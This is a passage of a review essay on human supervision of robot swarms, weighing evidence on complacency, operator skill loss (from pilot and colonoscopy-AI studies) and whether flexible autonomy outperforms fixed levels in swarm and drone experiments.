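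People's trust in the swarm was almost unrelated to how soon they intervened. The drone experiment, in which trust did predict reliance, measured a different behaviour, so the two results need not conflict. Rejecting a recommendation is a fairly clear sign of doubt, but an operator may change a swarm's heading because they distrust it or only because they have seen a better place to search. An operator who has noticed the problem may also have good reason to wait, because of neglect benevolence.

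Neither the detection experiments nor Hamdan's could have revealed much complacency. In the flight simulator, the effect appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation, whereas the swarm trials lasted 30 seconds or three minutes. The participants also knew to expect trouble, and Hamdan's display alerted them when it came. *Exploring human-swarm interaction dynamics in cyber-physical systems* (2024) varied how often a swarm failed to follow its operator's commands, which would suit a study of complacency well. But its reported results for 20 experienced strategy-game players concern brain and eye signals, such as mental workload and pupil size, not how many failures the players missed.

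### A flexible level that never changes

Operators in the flight simulator became complacent only when they had other tasks to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant. Both conditions can occur with a flexible swarm. If the swarm works well for hours, its operator may never see a reason to change its autonomy, so Hussein and colleagues consider adjustable autonomy vulnerable to complacency too.

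Letting software decide when to change the level of autonomy does not by itself keep operators checking. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, used a mixed-initiative swarm in which control passed between the human and the swarm when performance declined. With such a trigger, a swarm that performs well keeps control, and its operator continues to watch, as they would under a fixed high level of autonomy. The operator may even check less, assuming the software will hand back control if anything goes wrong.

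The performance-based group in the 1996 experiment had a different trigger, which was how well each person monitored the system. That is closer to what a designer would want, but monitoring can only be scored when failures occur. The researchers had built failures into the simulation and knew when each one occurred. A swarm that rarely fails provides few failures to score, and if the software could recognise every failure the operator missed, it could report them itself. A designer could insert test failures, such as old pictures of victims labelled as rubble. These might keep the operator alert without any change in the level of autonomy, but they would also take up time during a real rescue.

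A timed handover avoids this difficulty, and it worked in the model-based group. The designer can choose the time in advance, without measuring the operator or the swarm. The benefit seems to come from the operator doing the task from time to time, so permission to change the level does little if nobody uses it.

Filler tasks may keep underloaded operators from getting bored, but in the 1993 study, competing tasks made people miss failures. A filler task that involves the swarm, such as reviewing a sample of its recent decisions, should be safer than unrelated work.

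An operator can take over only some of a swarm's work. Nobody can manage the spacing and headings of a hundred robots for ten minutes, but an operator could classify the robots' pictures. They could probably keep up in a quiet phase but not in a surge, and someone scheduling the handover before the mission cannot know which phase it will fall in.

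## Do operators lose the skill to take over?

An operator who notices a fault still has to deal with it, perhaps without much practice. Suppose the robots in the earthquake search handle every retrieval for a year, until a fault wipes their record of searched streets. The operator then has to decide, in the middle of a rescue, which streets to search and which robots to send.

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong. Automation also removes the everyday work that would have prepared the operator to take over.

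The argument covers both manual skill and knowledge. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. With a novice, it swings above and below the target. Someone who has only monitored the plant for a long time may become a novice again, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their clumsy correction. People also recall knowledge less easily if they seldom use it, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Yet operators usually take over in unusual conditions, when they need more skill than normal.

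Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills fade, and her argument concerns how much the automation does, regardless of whether that amount can change. An operator gets practice on every mission with a swarm fixed at a low level of autonomy, but almost none with a flexible swarm that stays at a high level for a year.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

"Ironies of Automation" (1983) reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Swarm operators may lack such skills from the start. Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot, but many swarm operators will probably never have steered a robot through rubble or organised a search without software.

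A refresher course can restore a skill someone once had, but a person who never learned it needs full training. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article about AI in medicine, raises a similar concern about early-career doctors who rely on AI so much that they don't learn from experience. Most evidence on skill loss comes from studying experts, so it is of little use for understanding people who never had the skill.

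### Pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In one part of the test, they flew by hand along a route the computer had worked out. In another, they navigated without that computer, using charts and radio beacons. The table shows how often they made significant errors.

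| Skill | Error | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying, with no autopilot or guidance | Off course on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying, with no autopilot or guidance | More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigating without the computer | Wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigating without the computer | Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
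| Navigating without the computer | Wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but only one pilot navigated the whole route without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

The pilots also struggled to diagnose faults. Casner and colleagues switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one of the pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such problems in their airline's training did no better than the others.

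Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation for practice, so the pilots had something like adjustable autonomy. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew without the autopilot while a display showed them how to move the controls. Only two also turned off that display, and none practised the skill that most needed practice, navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route.

The main objection is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. Without earlier scores, they could not show that anyone had got worse, and navigating without a computer may just be harder than hand-flying. In a 1971 study that partly fills this gap, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.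 However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas a pilot who supervises automation can still follow what it is doing.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively check the computer's work. In the 2014 experiment, pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But less capable or less motivated pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, so the correlation doesn't show that checking preserves skill.

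### Doctors before and after AI

A study of colonoscopy includes the earlier measurements that the pilot experiment lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

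In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex.

The patients may still have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may also have spent less time on each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which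 later patients were examined without AI.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their own detection may have declined, with the software only partly making up for it. But a change in the patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

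Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time, to rule out other changes over time as an explanation for their result. They suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, the problem was closer to complacency than to lost ability.

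A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance.

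The result does not rule out a loss, since the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may appear while doctors switch between working with and without AI, as in Poland, and disappear once the AI is removed.

However, a Japanese study found no decline in detection without AI, even while AI remained in use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Pedersen and colleagues note, though, that doctors may improve over so long a period, which could hide a loss of skill.

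The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors provide some evidence about learning. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, but not for changes in the mix of patients, and found that final performance was about the same as at the start, despite some 17 months of extra experience. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have learned most of what practice could teach them, since each had done at least 100 examinations before the trial.

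Colonoscopy software leaves the doctor in charge of the camera and the examination. A swarm that runs a whole search takes away far more of its operator's practice, so these studies might underestimate the risk to swarm operators. The studies also measured routine detection, not how well doctors take over when software fails.

### What Hilburn's chapter covers

*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* cites Brian Hilburn's chapter on air traffic control for the claim that fixed autonomy causes skill degradation. In the chapter's abstract, Hilburn lists the loss of manual skills among several problems that people had associated with "the wholesale use of automation". He also mentions preliminary evidence that adaptive automation might help people keep their manual skills. But the results in the abstract concern mental workload and include no measurement of skill before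 and after a period of automation, so they cannot show that fixed autonomy causes skill degradation.

The wider literature on flexible automation also offers little evidence about skill loss. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared flexible automation with fixed automation or manual control. None measured long-term skill retention, but two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used fixed automation. The other suggested that performance declined slightly after adaptive automation because the automation had handled critical parts of the task.

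Swarm experiments usually don't measure skill loss. Hamdan's and Capiola's trials were far too short for a skill to fade. The OFFSET commanders stayed in regular practice, and Adams and colleagues studied their workload. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test swarm operators' manual performance, have them supervise a highly autonomous swarm for some months, and test them again. They would also need a comparison group that kept practising.

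### The skills a swarm operator needs

An operator must be able to interpret the swarm's patterns, divide the robots between areas and judge when to intervene. These skills differ from a drone pilot's because few operators will ever need to steer a hundred robots by hand.

Timing may be the hardest of these to learn. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* notes that a low rescue rate does not show whether the swarm, the human or the interaction between them is at fault. Even when the swarm is visibly breaking apart, it may need either more intervention or less. Because of neglect benevolence, an order that would help if given in twenty seconds may do harm if given now. If Bainbridge is right that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, operators can learn timing only by giving some orders too early and seeing what happens.

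These skills resemble the pilots' navigation and diagnosis more than their hand-flying, so they may fade faster. A highly autonomous swarm would affect some of them more than others. An attentive operator can practise reading the swarm on every mission but gets no practice at dividing it into groups if the software always does that. In the earthquake search, the operator would also stay practised at flying drones, but that would help little if they had to reorganise the ground robots.

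### Practice without flexible autonomy

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. In a swarm mission, this would count as flexible autonomy, but a team could get a similar benefit by running some whole missions at a lower fixed level. If operators allocated the robots themselves in every tenth exercise, they would practise this skill regularly. Exercises are better suited to this than real rescues, where slower decisions could lead to deaths.

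Bainbridge recommended simulators where manual periods are impractical. Operators can learn how a plant generally behaves from a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Similarly, an operator could probably learn to divide robots between streets on a simple swarm simulator. To learn when to give orders, the operator would need one that reproduces how long the real robots take to settle and how long messages take to reach them.

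A simulator can also provide much more practice than real failures do. For example, an operator who supervises a swarm for 100 hours a month and has to take over for five minutes every 50 hours gets ten minutes of practice a month. One hour in the simulator provides six times as much. Operators get less practice from missions when the swarm is more reliable, which is why Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

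The content of that practice matters too. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training covers too few kinds of failure, which would explain why it did not help the pilots in their study. A swarm operator who rehearses the same radio fault every month may be no better prepared for a corrupted map. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies and using faults unfamiliar to the trainee.

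Operators could also practise making decisions during a mission without taking control or changing the swarm's level of autonomy. Airline crews are supposed to check the flight computer's descent calculations against a rough estimate of their own. A swarm operator could likewise decide where to send a group before looking at the swarm's choice, then compare the two. This takes effort, though, and Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep their minds on automation that seldom fails.

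The team needs to check that its chosen method works. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes that doctors periodically handle cases without AI, so that researchers can measure the doctors' unaided skill. The same approach would suit swarm operators, who could run simulated searches of similar difficulty at regular intervals. If scores fell, the team could schedule more practice without changing how the swarm worked on missions.

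Refresher sessions would not be enough for operators who had never learned to manage a swarm themselves. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on pilots having mastered hand-flying first, and may not hold if airlines reduce that training. A new swarm operator might therefore run searches with a dozen simulated robots at a low level of autonomy before supervising a hundred that mostly run themselves.

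## Do flexible teams outperform fixed ones?

A fixed level of autonomy might sometimes overload the operator or dull their awareness, yet the team could still rescue more people than a flexible one. To find out, researchers have to give both kinds of team the same mission. The result depends heavily on which fixed level they choose, because almost any arrangement looks good compared with a level no sensible designer would pick, such as steering every robot by hand while doing a second job. A designer deciding whether to build a flexible swarm needs to know whether it would beat the best fixed level.

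### Twenty novices and 32 robots

The most direct test with a swarm is in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*. Twenty people who had never controlled a swarm each supervised 32 simulated robots. The robots flocked across a 200-by-200-metre area with obstacles and 100 hidden targets. A target counted as found once at least one robot had sensed it for a set time. Each person did three five-minute trials in each of three conditions, and the order of the conditions varied between people.

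- In the manual condition, the operator set the swarm's heading by dragging a line on the screen. The robots avoided obstacles but could not choose a new heading, so they could not leave a dead end by themselves.
- In the autonomous condition, a search algorithm set the headings and the operator could only watch.
- In the mixed-initiative condition, control passed between the operator and the algorithm.

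The first two are fixed levels of autonomy, one low and one high. Only the third is flexible.

Mixed-initiative trials began with the algorithm in control. Software counted the targets found in the previous 15 seconds and showed a warning if there were three or fewer. If the count stayed that low for ten seconds, the software recommended handing control to the other party and started a ten-second countdown. If the operator had not switched control when the countdown ended, the software switched it. The operator could switch control at any time, including immediately after a forced switch.

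| Condition | Mean targets found | Mean trust (−10 to +10) | Correlation of trust with current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.3 | 5.1 | −0.08 |
| Mixed-initiative | 66.4 | 4.0 | −0.01 |
| Autonomous | 55.6 | 2.6 | 0.14 |

The fixed manual level beat the flexible one by about eight targets. Nam and colleagues call the difference not significant, but they report no test comparing the two conditions directly. Workload on NASA-TLX was much lower under full autonomy than in either of the other conditions, so the flexible condition did worse than the manual one without clearly reducing workload.

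The algorithm was in control for 38% of the mixed-initiative time. If the swarm had found targets at its usual autonomous rate during that time and at its usual manual rate for the rest, it would have found 0.38 × 55.6 + 0.62 × 74.3 = 67.2 targets. It actually found 66.4. The estimate is rough, because targets become scarcer as a trial goes on, but it suggests that the flexible team performed about as well as a time-weighted average of the two fixed teams and gained nothing from the timing of its switches.

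The switching rule may explain why. Manual teams found an average of 3.7 targets every 15 seconds, so an operator performing normally would often have dropped to three, the level that triggered the warning, especially late in a trial when most targets were gone. The software then recommended switching to the algorithm, which averaged only 2.8. Participants followed 99% of the recommendations and almost never switched without one, so in practice the software's recommendations determined when control switched.

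The result depends heavily on the algorithm, which was guaranteed to search the whole area only if it had enough time. With a better algorithm or a longer search, the autonomous condition might have come first. Five minutes is also too short for manual operators to tire or for passive ones to get bored. And the participants had no other task on which to use any attention that autonomy freed.

Nam and colleagues take the correlations in the last column as a sign that passive operators were more aware of how well the swarm was performing. In the mixed-initiative trials, too, trust was correlated with performance while the algorithm was in control (0.27) but not significantly while the operator was (0.12). These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.14 means that performance accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust. The experiment also did not test what operators knew about the swarm.

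People trusted the autonomous swarm least. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the participants' loss of control, but average trust also rose with the number of targets found, so participants may have been judging the swarm by its results.

### People and algorithms on different maps

Flexible autonomy can beat the best fixed level only if different levels are best at different times. Suppose a mission has several phases, where phase i takes up a share w_i of the mission and a team using autonomy level a has performance S(a, i) in that phase.

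- The best fixed level scores the highest value of Σ w_i S(a, i) that any single level can reach.
- A team that always switches perfectly scores Σ w_i × (the highest S(a, i) in phase i).

The second score is never lower than the first, and the two are equal if one level is best in every phase. A real team loses part of any advantage when it switches levels late or mistakenly.

An experiment published in 2013 provides figures for these formulas. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 32 people direct swarms of 50 to 200 robots in five-minute missions to gather information, which lost value until robots collected it. Sycara and Lewis summarise the same experiment. Half of the operators selected groups of robots and gave them orders, while the others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby.

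The researchers also ran five algorithms without an operator. The table shows the share of all information that swarms of 100 robots collected under the two kinds of human control and three of the algorithms. In the first algorithm, robots moved at random. In the second, they did the same but stopped to collect any information they sensed. In the third, they spread out by repelling each other and called as many as ten robots to each find.

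| Map | People selecting groups | People placing beacons | Random movement | Random movement with collecting | Spreading out and calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Cluttered | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Structured | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Cluttered and structured | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

The swarm moved randomly if the operator gave no orders after the start. On the open map, the novices would therefore have collected more by leaving the robots alone.

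Suppose a mission spends half its time on open ground and half in the structured map, which has rooms and narrow corridors. An operator who selects groups throughout would collect 42% on average, and the algorithm that combines random movement with collecting would collect 49%. A team that uses this algorithm in the open and the operator indoors would collect about 52%, so flexibility adds nearly three percentage points if every switch is perfect. However, the algorithm that spreads out beats the operator in both places and collects 57.5% on its own. A team with that algorithm gains nothing by switching to the operator and collects more than one that switches perfectly between the operator and random movement.

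The example uses averages from separate missions, and on the structured map the difference between the operators and the weaker algorithm was not statistically significant. It still shows how much the case for flexibility depends on the designer's algorithm. An operator may look useful indoors only because the automation there is poor.

The operator's skill also changes the ranking. One person who had helped design the interface collected 72% on the open map by selecting groups, more than the weaker algorithm's average. A larger swarm, however, favored the algorithm. When Kolling and colleagues increased the swarm from 50 to 200 robots but kept its total capability about the same, the share that people collected fell from 37% to 31% with group selection and from 39% to 27% with beacons, while the weaker algorithm stayed at about 35%. A designer might therefore choose a low fixed level of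 autonomy for an expert with 50 robots and a high one for a novice with 200.

Operators of the human-directed swarms also could not switch on the automatic collecting that the autonomous swarms used. Kolling and colleagues gave them only general-purpose behaviours, because designers of a real swarm cannot foresee every mission. Copying automatic collecting by hand would have taken more than two hundred actions per mission. The experiment therefore had no flexible condition, and its operators might have done much better with the algorithm's help. Kolling and colleagues suggest combining human control with the algorithm to gain the advantages of both.

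Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, studied a target search in which operators could let the swarm disperse by its own algorithm, send it to points they chose, or combine the two modes. Among many obstacles and small passageways, the swarm needed some human influence, but too much made it perform worse. According to Nam and colleagues, the swarm did best when operators used both modes.

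This is the clearest result in favour of a flexible swarm, because the combination beat both a low level and a high one. It fits the formulas, since a dispersion algorithm can fill open ground but may need a person to send robots through a narrow door. If the operators chose how much to intervene, though, their interventions may not explain all of the decline at high levels of influence, because people probably intervene more when a swarm is already doing badly.

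Coppin and Legras (2012) let operators choose the level of autonomy for each part of the control task, such as analysing information or selecting an action, while a swarm patrolled an area and pursued intruders. According to Nam and colleagues, people viewed the system positively because they could change its level of autonomy. This suggests that operators would accept adjustable autonomy, but it doesn't show that they perform better with it.

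### Limiting the operator's influence

Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall took a different approach in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, the swarm experiment that Barca cites on human influence. They varied how strongly the operator could pull the robots away from what they would otherwise do.

The simulated swarm of 100 robots imitated honeybees looking for a nest. Robots left a central hub, assessed any site they found, and returned to advertise it to the others. The swarm chose a site once enough robots agreed on it. Operators could attract robots to a place by putting a beacon there. Each of the 36 participants worked in one of three arrangements.

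- With high influence, they could have eight beacons active at once.
- With low influence, they could have one.
- With adaptive influence, they could have one, and software also limited how many robots would follow it. Between one and five robots could leave the hub in the beacon's direction, depending on its distance, and no more could follow until robots came back from that direction.

The adaptive arrangement was meant to let the swarm check the operator's idea before committing many robots to it. Each participant did three missions of up to 16 minutes. Their map was accurate in one mission, lacked the best site in another, and gave the wrong quality for most or all of the sites in the third. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

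| Operator's map | High influence | Low influence | Adaptive influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Best site missing | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wrong qualities | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All missions | 69% | 61% | 50% |

The flexible arrangement came last, although all three arrangements beat the 34% that the swarm achieved in simulations without an operator. The closest comparison is between low and adaptive influence, because both allowed a single beacon. Adding the software was associated with a fall from 61% to 50%, but the overall differences between arrangements could easily be due to chance.

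Earlier tests with simulated operators had instead favored the adaptive swarm. One simulated operator kept putting beacons on the site that its initial information rated highest, whatever the swarm reported. With this operator, the adaptive swarm chose the best site 52% of the time, compared with 34% for the better fixed arrangement. With a more responsive operator, the figures were 63% and 46%. Real people were more careful. With high influence, they placed about 20 beacons a minute when they could have placed 67, and they tended to explore and check what the map showed. The software protected the swarm from stubborn operators, but it also restrained sensible ones. For example, when a swarm was split between two similar sites, operators with adaptive influence could not send enough robots to settle the choice.

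The results give some support to flexibility. Low influence worked best when the map was accurate and high influence when it was not, and this interaction was statistically significant. A team that always had the better arrangement would have succeeded in 30 of 36 missions, or 83%. But that figure comes from choosing the better arrangement after seeing the results, in groups of 12, and none of the differences between low and high influence on the same kind of map was significant. The software would also have to detect when the operator's map was wrong, and if it could do that, it could correct the map.

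### Small teams of vehicles

Researchers have compared more levels of autonomy in small teams of robots and drones, which are not swarms. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with 80 people in total. One experiment, with 11 people, compared flexible control with a fixed level.

In that experiment, three robots chased three opponents through a maze. To tag an opponent, two robots had to be close to it at the same time. At random moments a game of Tetris interrupted the operator, who could then neither see nor command the robots. At the fixed level, the operator steered the robots by remote control. In the simplest flexible condition, the operator could also order a robot to wander or to follow an opponent. In other conditions, robots could change their own behaviour, for example by following an opponent they met while wandering.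 Some conditions also added a command that moved the whole team.

The robots stayed near opponents most often in two of the conditions where they could change their own behaviour, and least often under remote control. Adjustable and adaptive autonomy also tended to shorten the game. But during each game of Tetris, nobody was steering the remote-controlled robots, while a wandering robot could keep searching. A fair fixed alternative would have had robots that always wandered, followed opponents and freed themselves when stuck. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the ability to change levels and how much from the robots' ability to act by themselves.

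Two of the other experiments suggest ways to make a fixed level work better. In one, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving sums. When the robot followed a path by itself, people took longer to notice that it had stopped than when they were steering it. Adding a sound and a flashing icon removed this difference without changing the robot's autonomy. In the other, 23 people controlled three robots at various fixed levels. In the most complicated maze, people who had to steer at least two of the robots by hand did better than predicted by a model in which they guided each robot to a goal in turn. Instead, they spread the robots out and sent each one only to goals that appeared nearby. Operators can therefore adapt to overload even when the level of autonomy is fixed, and a model that leaves this out exaggerates the harm of a fixed level.

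In the remaining experiment, 30 people planned the arrival times of three robots. They found the job harder and produced riskier plans when they could alter individual paths than when they set arrival times or costs for the team.

A 2022 experiment shows how well a fixed level can work when demand is steady. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, analysed data from 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute missions. The drones photographed possible targets, and someone or something had to classify each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each participant worked at four fixed levels:

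- manual, where the operator classified every target
- advice, where the drone suggested an answer and the operator entered one
- consent, where the drone filled in its answer and the operator confirmed or changed it
- veto, where the drone's answer stood unless the operator changed it

Accuracy was 84% at the manual level, 85% with advice, 89% with consent and 89% with veto. Workload scores were 61, 61, 54 and 53. Consent and veto were significantly better than the two lower levels on both measures, and were less stressful. But people corrected fewer of the drones' classification errors as autonomy rose, and they found fewer missed targets with veto than with consent. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent.

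Advice and consent gave the operator the same information. The main difference was whether the drone's answer was already selected in a menu, which saved the operator a step. Much of the apparent benefit of a higher level may have come from saving that step. The drones missed two of 26 targets and misclassified two more, so with nobody checking them they would have got 22 right, or 85%. People did about as well at the manual level.

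The study had no flexible condition. Switching from consent to veto might have helped if a surge had made it impossible to confirm every answer. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that future systems could switch levels when workload changes.

Such a swap could confuse the operator. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which people assigned tasks to drones and then planned new routes for them. The researchers set each job to low or high automation, and people completed both jobs faster when the two settings matched. A follow-up that gave people more work again found better performance with matching settings. It also found signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. Ruff and Calhoun warn that such errors could cancel out the benefit of automation. The settings could differ between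 jobs but did not change over time, so the experiments do not measure the drawbacks of flexible autonomy. But an operator who loses track of two fixed settings might well lose track of one that keeps changing.

In an earlier experiment in the same programme, high automation made route planning slower because people spent time checking its imperfect advice. A flexible system that raises autonomy when the workload surges could therefore add to the operator's work.

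### An adaptive aid that nearly always switched on

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) appears to show a clear advantage for flexibility. Sixteen people supervised a drone and a ground vehicle on five-minute missions. They identified targets from the air, dealt with obstacles on the ground, answered messages and watched a map for symbols that moved. They did everything by hand in some missions, while in others software could take over identifying targets halfway through. In the "static" condition it did so for everyone, and in the adaptive condition only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

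People noticed more changes, were more aware of the situation and had a lower workload with either kind of help than without it. Workload and change detection improved significantly more in the adaptive condition.

But the two kinds of help were almost the same. In a preliminary experiment, people noticed between 9% and 44% of changes, depending on the conditions, so few were likely to reach 50%. In the main experiment, the software stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same aid at the same time as in the static condition. The results were also the same when Parasuraman and colleagues left out the participants whose aid stayed off. The adaptive rule therefore seems unlikely to have caused the difference, and chance or some other difference between the conditions seems more likely.

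The static condition did not have fixed autonomy either, because it switched from manual to automated control halfway through. Only the manual condition kept a fixed level. The experiment lacked the obvious comparison, a condition in which software identified targets from start to finish.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two flexible arrangements for supervising several drones. Operators had a higher workload but noticed more changes when they changed the level of autonomy themselves than when software changed it according to their performance. This comparison can help in choosing between kinds of flexible autonomy, but it doesn't show whether either is better than a fixed level.

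### Air traffic and a laboratory control task

Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment also used a task very unlike controlling a swarm. People did a computer-based control task and monitored a second task. Automation of the main task alternated with manual control and was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level. The researchers compared these schedules with constant manual control and constant full automation.

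Performance and awareness on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. Performance was best at low levels, while awareness was highest at intermediate levels. How long the automation stayed on mattered more for the second task, which people monitored better when the main task was automated for longer. Goodrich and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that adjusting autonomy keeps people more engaged than pure supervision does. The experiment also suggests that designers of systems that switch levels still have to choose good levels, and that the best level for awareness may not be the best for performance.

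A peak in awareness at intermediate levels of automation might also explain why accounts of this experiment conflict. Comparing intermediate with high automation would show a fall in awareness, while the correlation across all levels could be weakly positive.

Brian Hilburn's work on air traffic control, which swarm researchers cite for skill loss, provides better evidence on workload. In an experiment published in 1997, Hilburn and colleagues gave controllers a computer aid for planning aircraft descents, which was either available all the time or came on only in heavy traffic. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic.

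This fits the queue model. An aid takes effort to consult and check, which may not be worthwhile when there are few aircraft, but it saves more effort than it takes when there are many. Traffic density is also easy to measure. However, the result concerns the controllers' workload, and a lower workload does not necessarily mean they directed the aircraft better.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The table lists the results by study. A dash means that there is no result to compare.

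| Study | Comparison | People | Performance | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Swarm: manual, mixed-initiative, autonomous | 20 | Manual best, autonomous worst | Lowest when autonomous | Trust tracked results slightly better when autonomous |
| Walker and colleagues | Swarm: algorithm, operator's commands, or both | – | Best with both | – | – |
| Kolling and colleagues | Swarm: human control, five algorithms | 32 | Best algorithms beat novices on every map | – | – |
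| Ashcraft and colleagues | Swarm: high, low and adaptive influence | 36 | 69%, 61% and 50% chose best site | – | – |
| Goodrich and colleagues | Three robots: remote control, four flexible modes | 11 | Flexible modes better | – | – |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Four drones: four fixed levels | 41 | Consent and veto most accurate | Lower with consent and veto | – |
| Ruff and Calhoun | Several drones: matching or mixed settings | – | Better with matching settings | – | Signs of mode errors with mixed settings |
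| Parasuraman and colleagues | Drone and ground vehicle: manual, timed aid, adaptive aid | 16 | Most changes noticed with adaptive aid | Lowest with adaptive aid | Higher with either aid |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Several drones: adjustable, adaptive | – | More changes noticed when adjustable | Higher when adjustable | – |
| Kaber and Endsley | Control task: constant or alternating automation | – | Best at low levels | Depended on time automated | Best at intermediate levels |
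| Hilburn and colleagues | Air traffic: constant aid, aid in heavy traffic | – | – | Lower with aid in heavy traffic | – |

Three of the swarm experiments compared a flexible arrangement with both a lower and a higher fixed level of autonomy. The flexible arrangement performed best only in Walker's experiment, and came second in Nam's and last in Ashcraft's. Even these experiments tested only two fixed levels, so the better of the two may not be the best possible. In Nam's search task, for example, an algorithm that ran by itself but let the operator pick the next region might have beaten all three conditions.

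Outside swarms, Hilburn's experiment comes closest to a fair test that favours flexibility, because the fixed alternative was a working aid that controllers could use throughout. The 1996 flight-simulator experiment also compared flexibility with constant automation, and found that ten minutes of manual control improved people's monitoring. Kaber and Endsley included constant control at both extremes, but found that the choice of level mattered more for the main task than how long the automation was on. The studies by Goodrich and colleagues and by Parasuraman and colleagues seem to favour flexibility most strongly, but they compared it only with fixed manual control, which was a poor choice for people with so much else to do.

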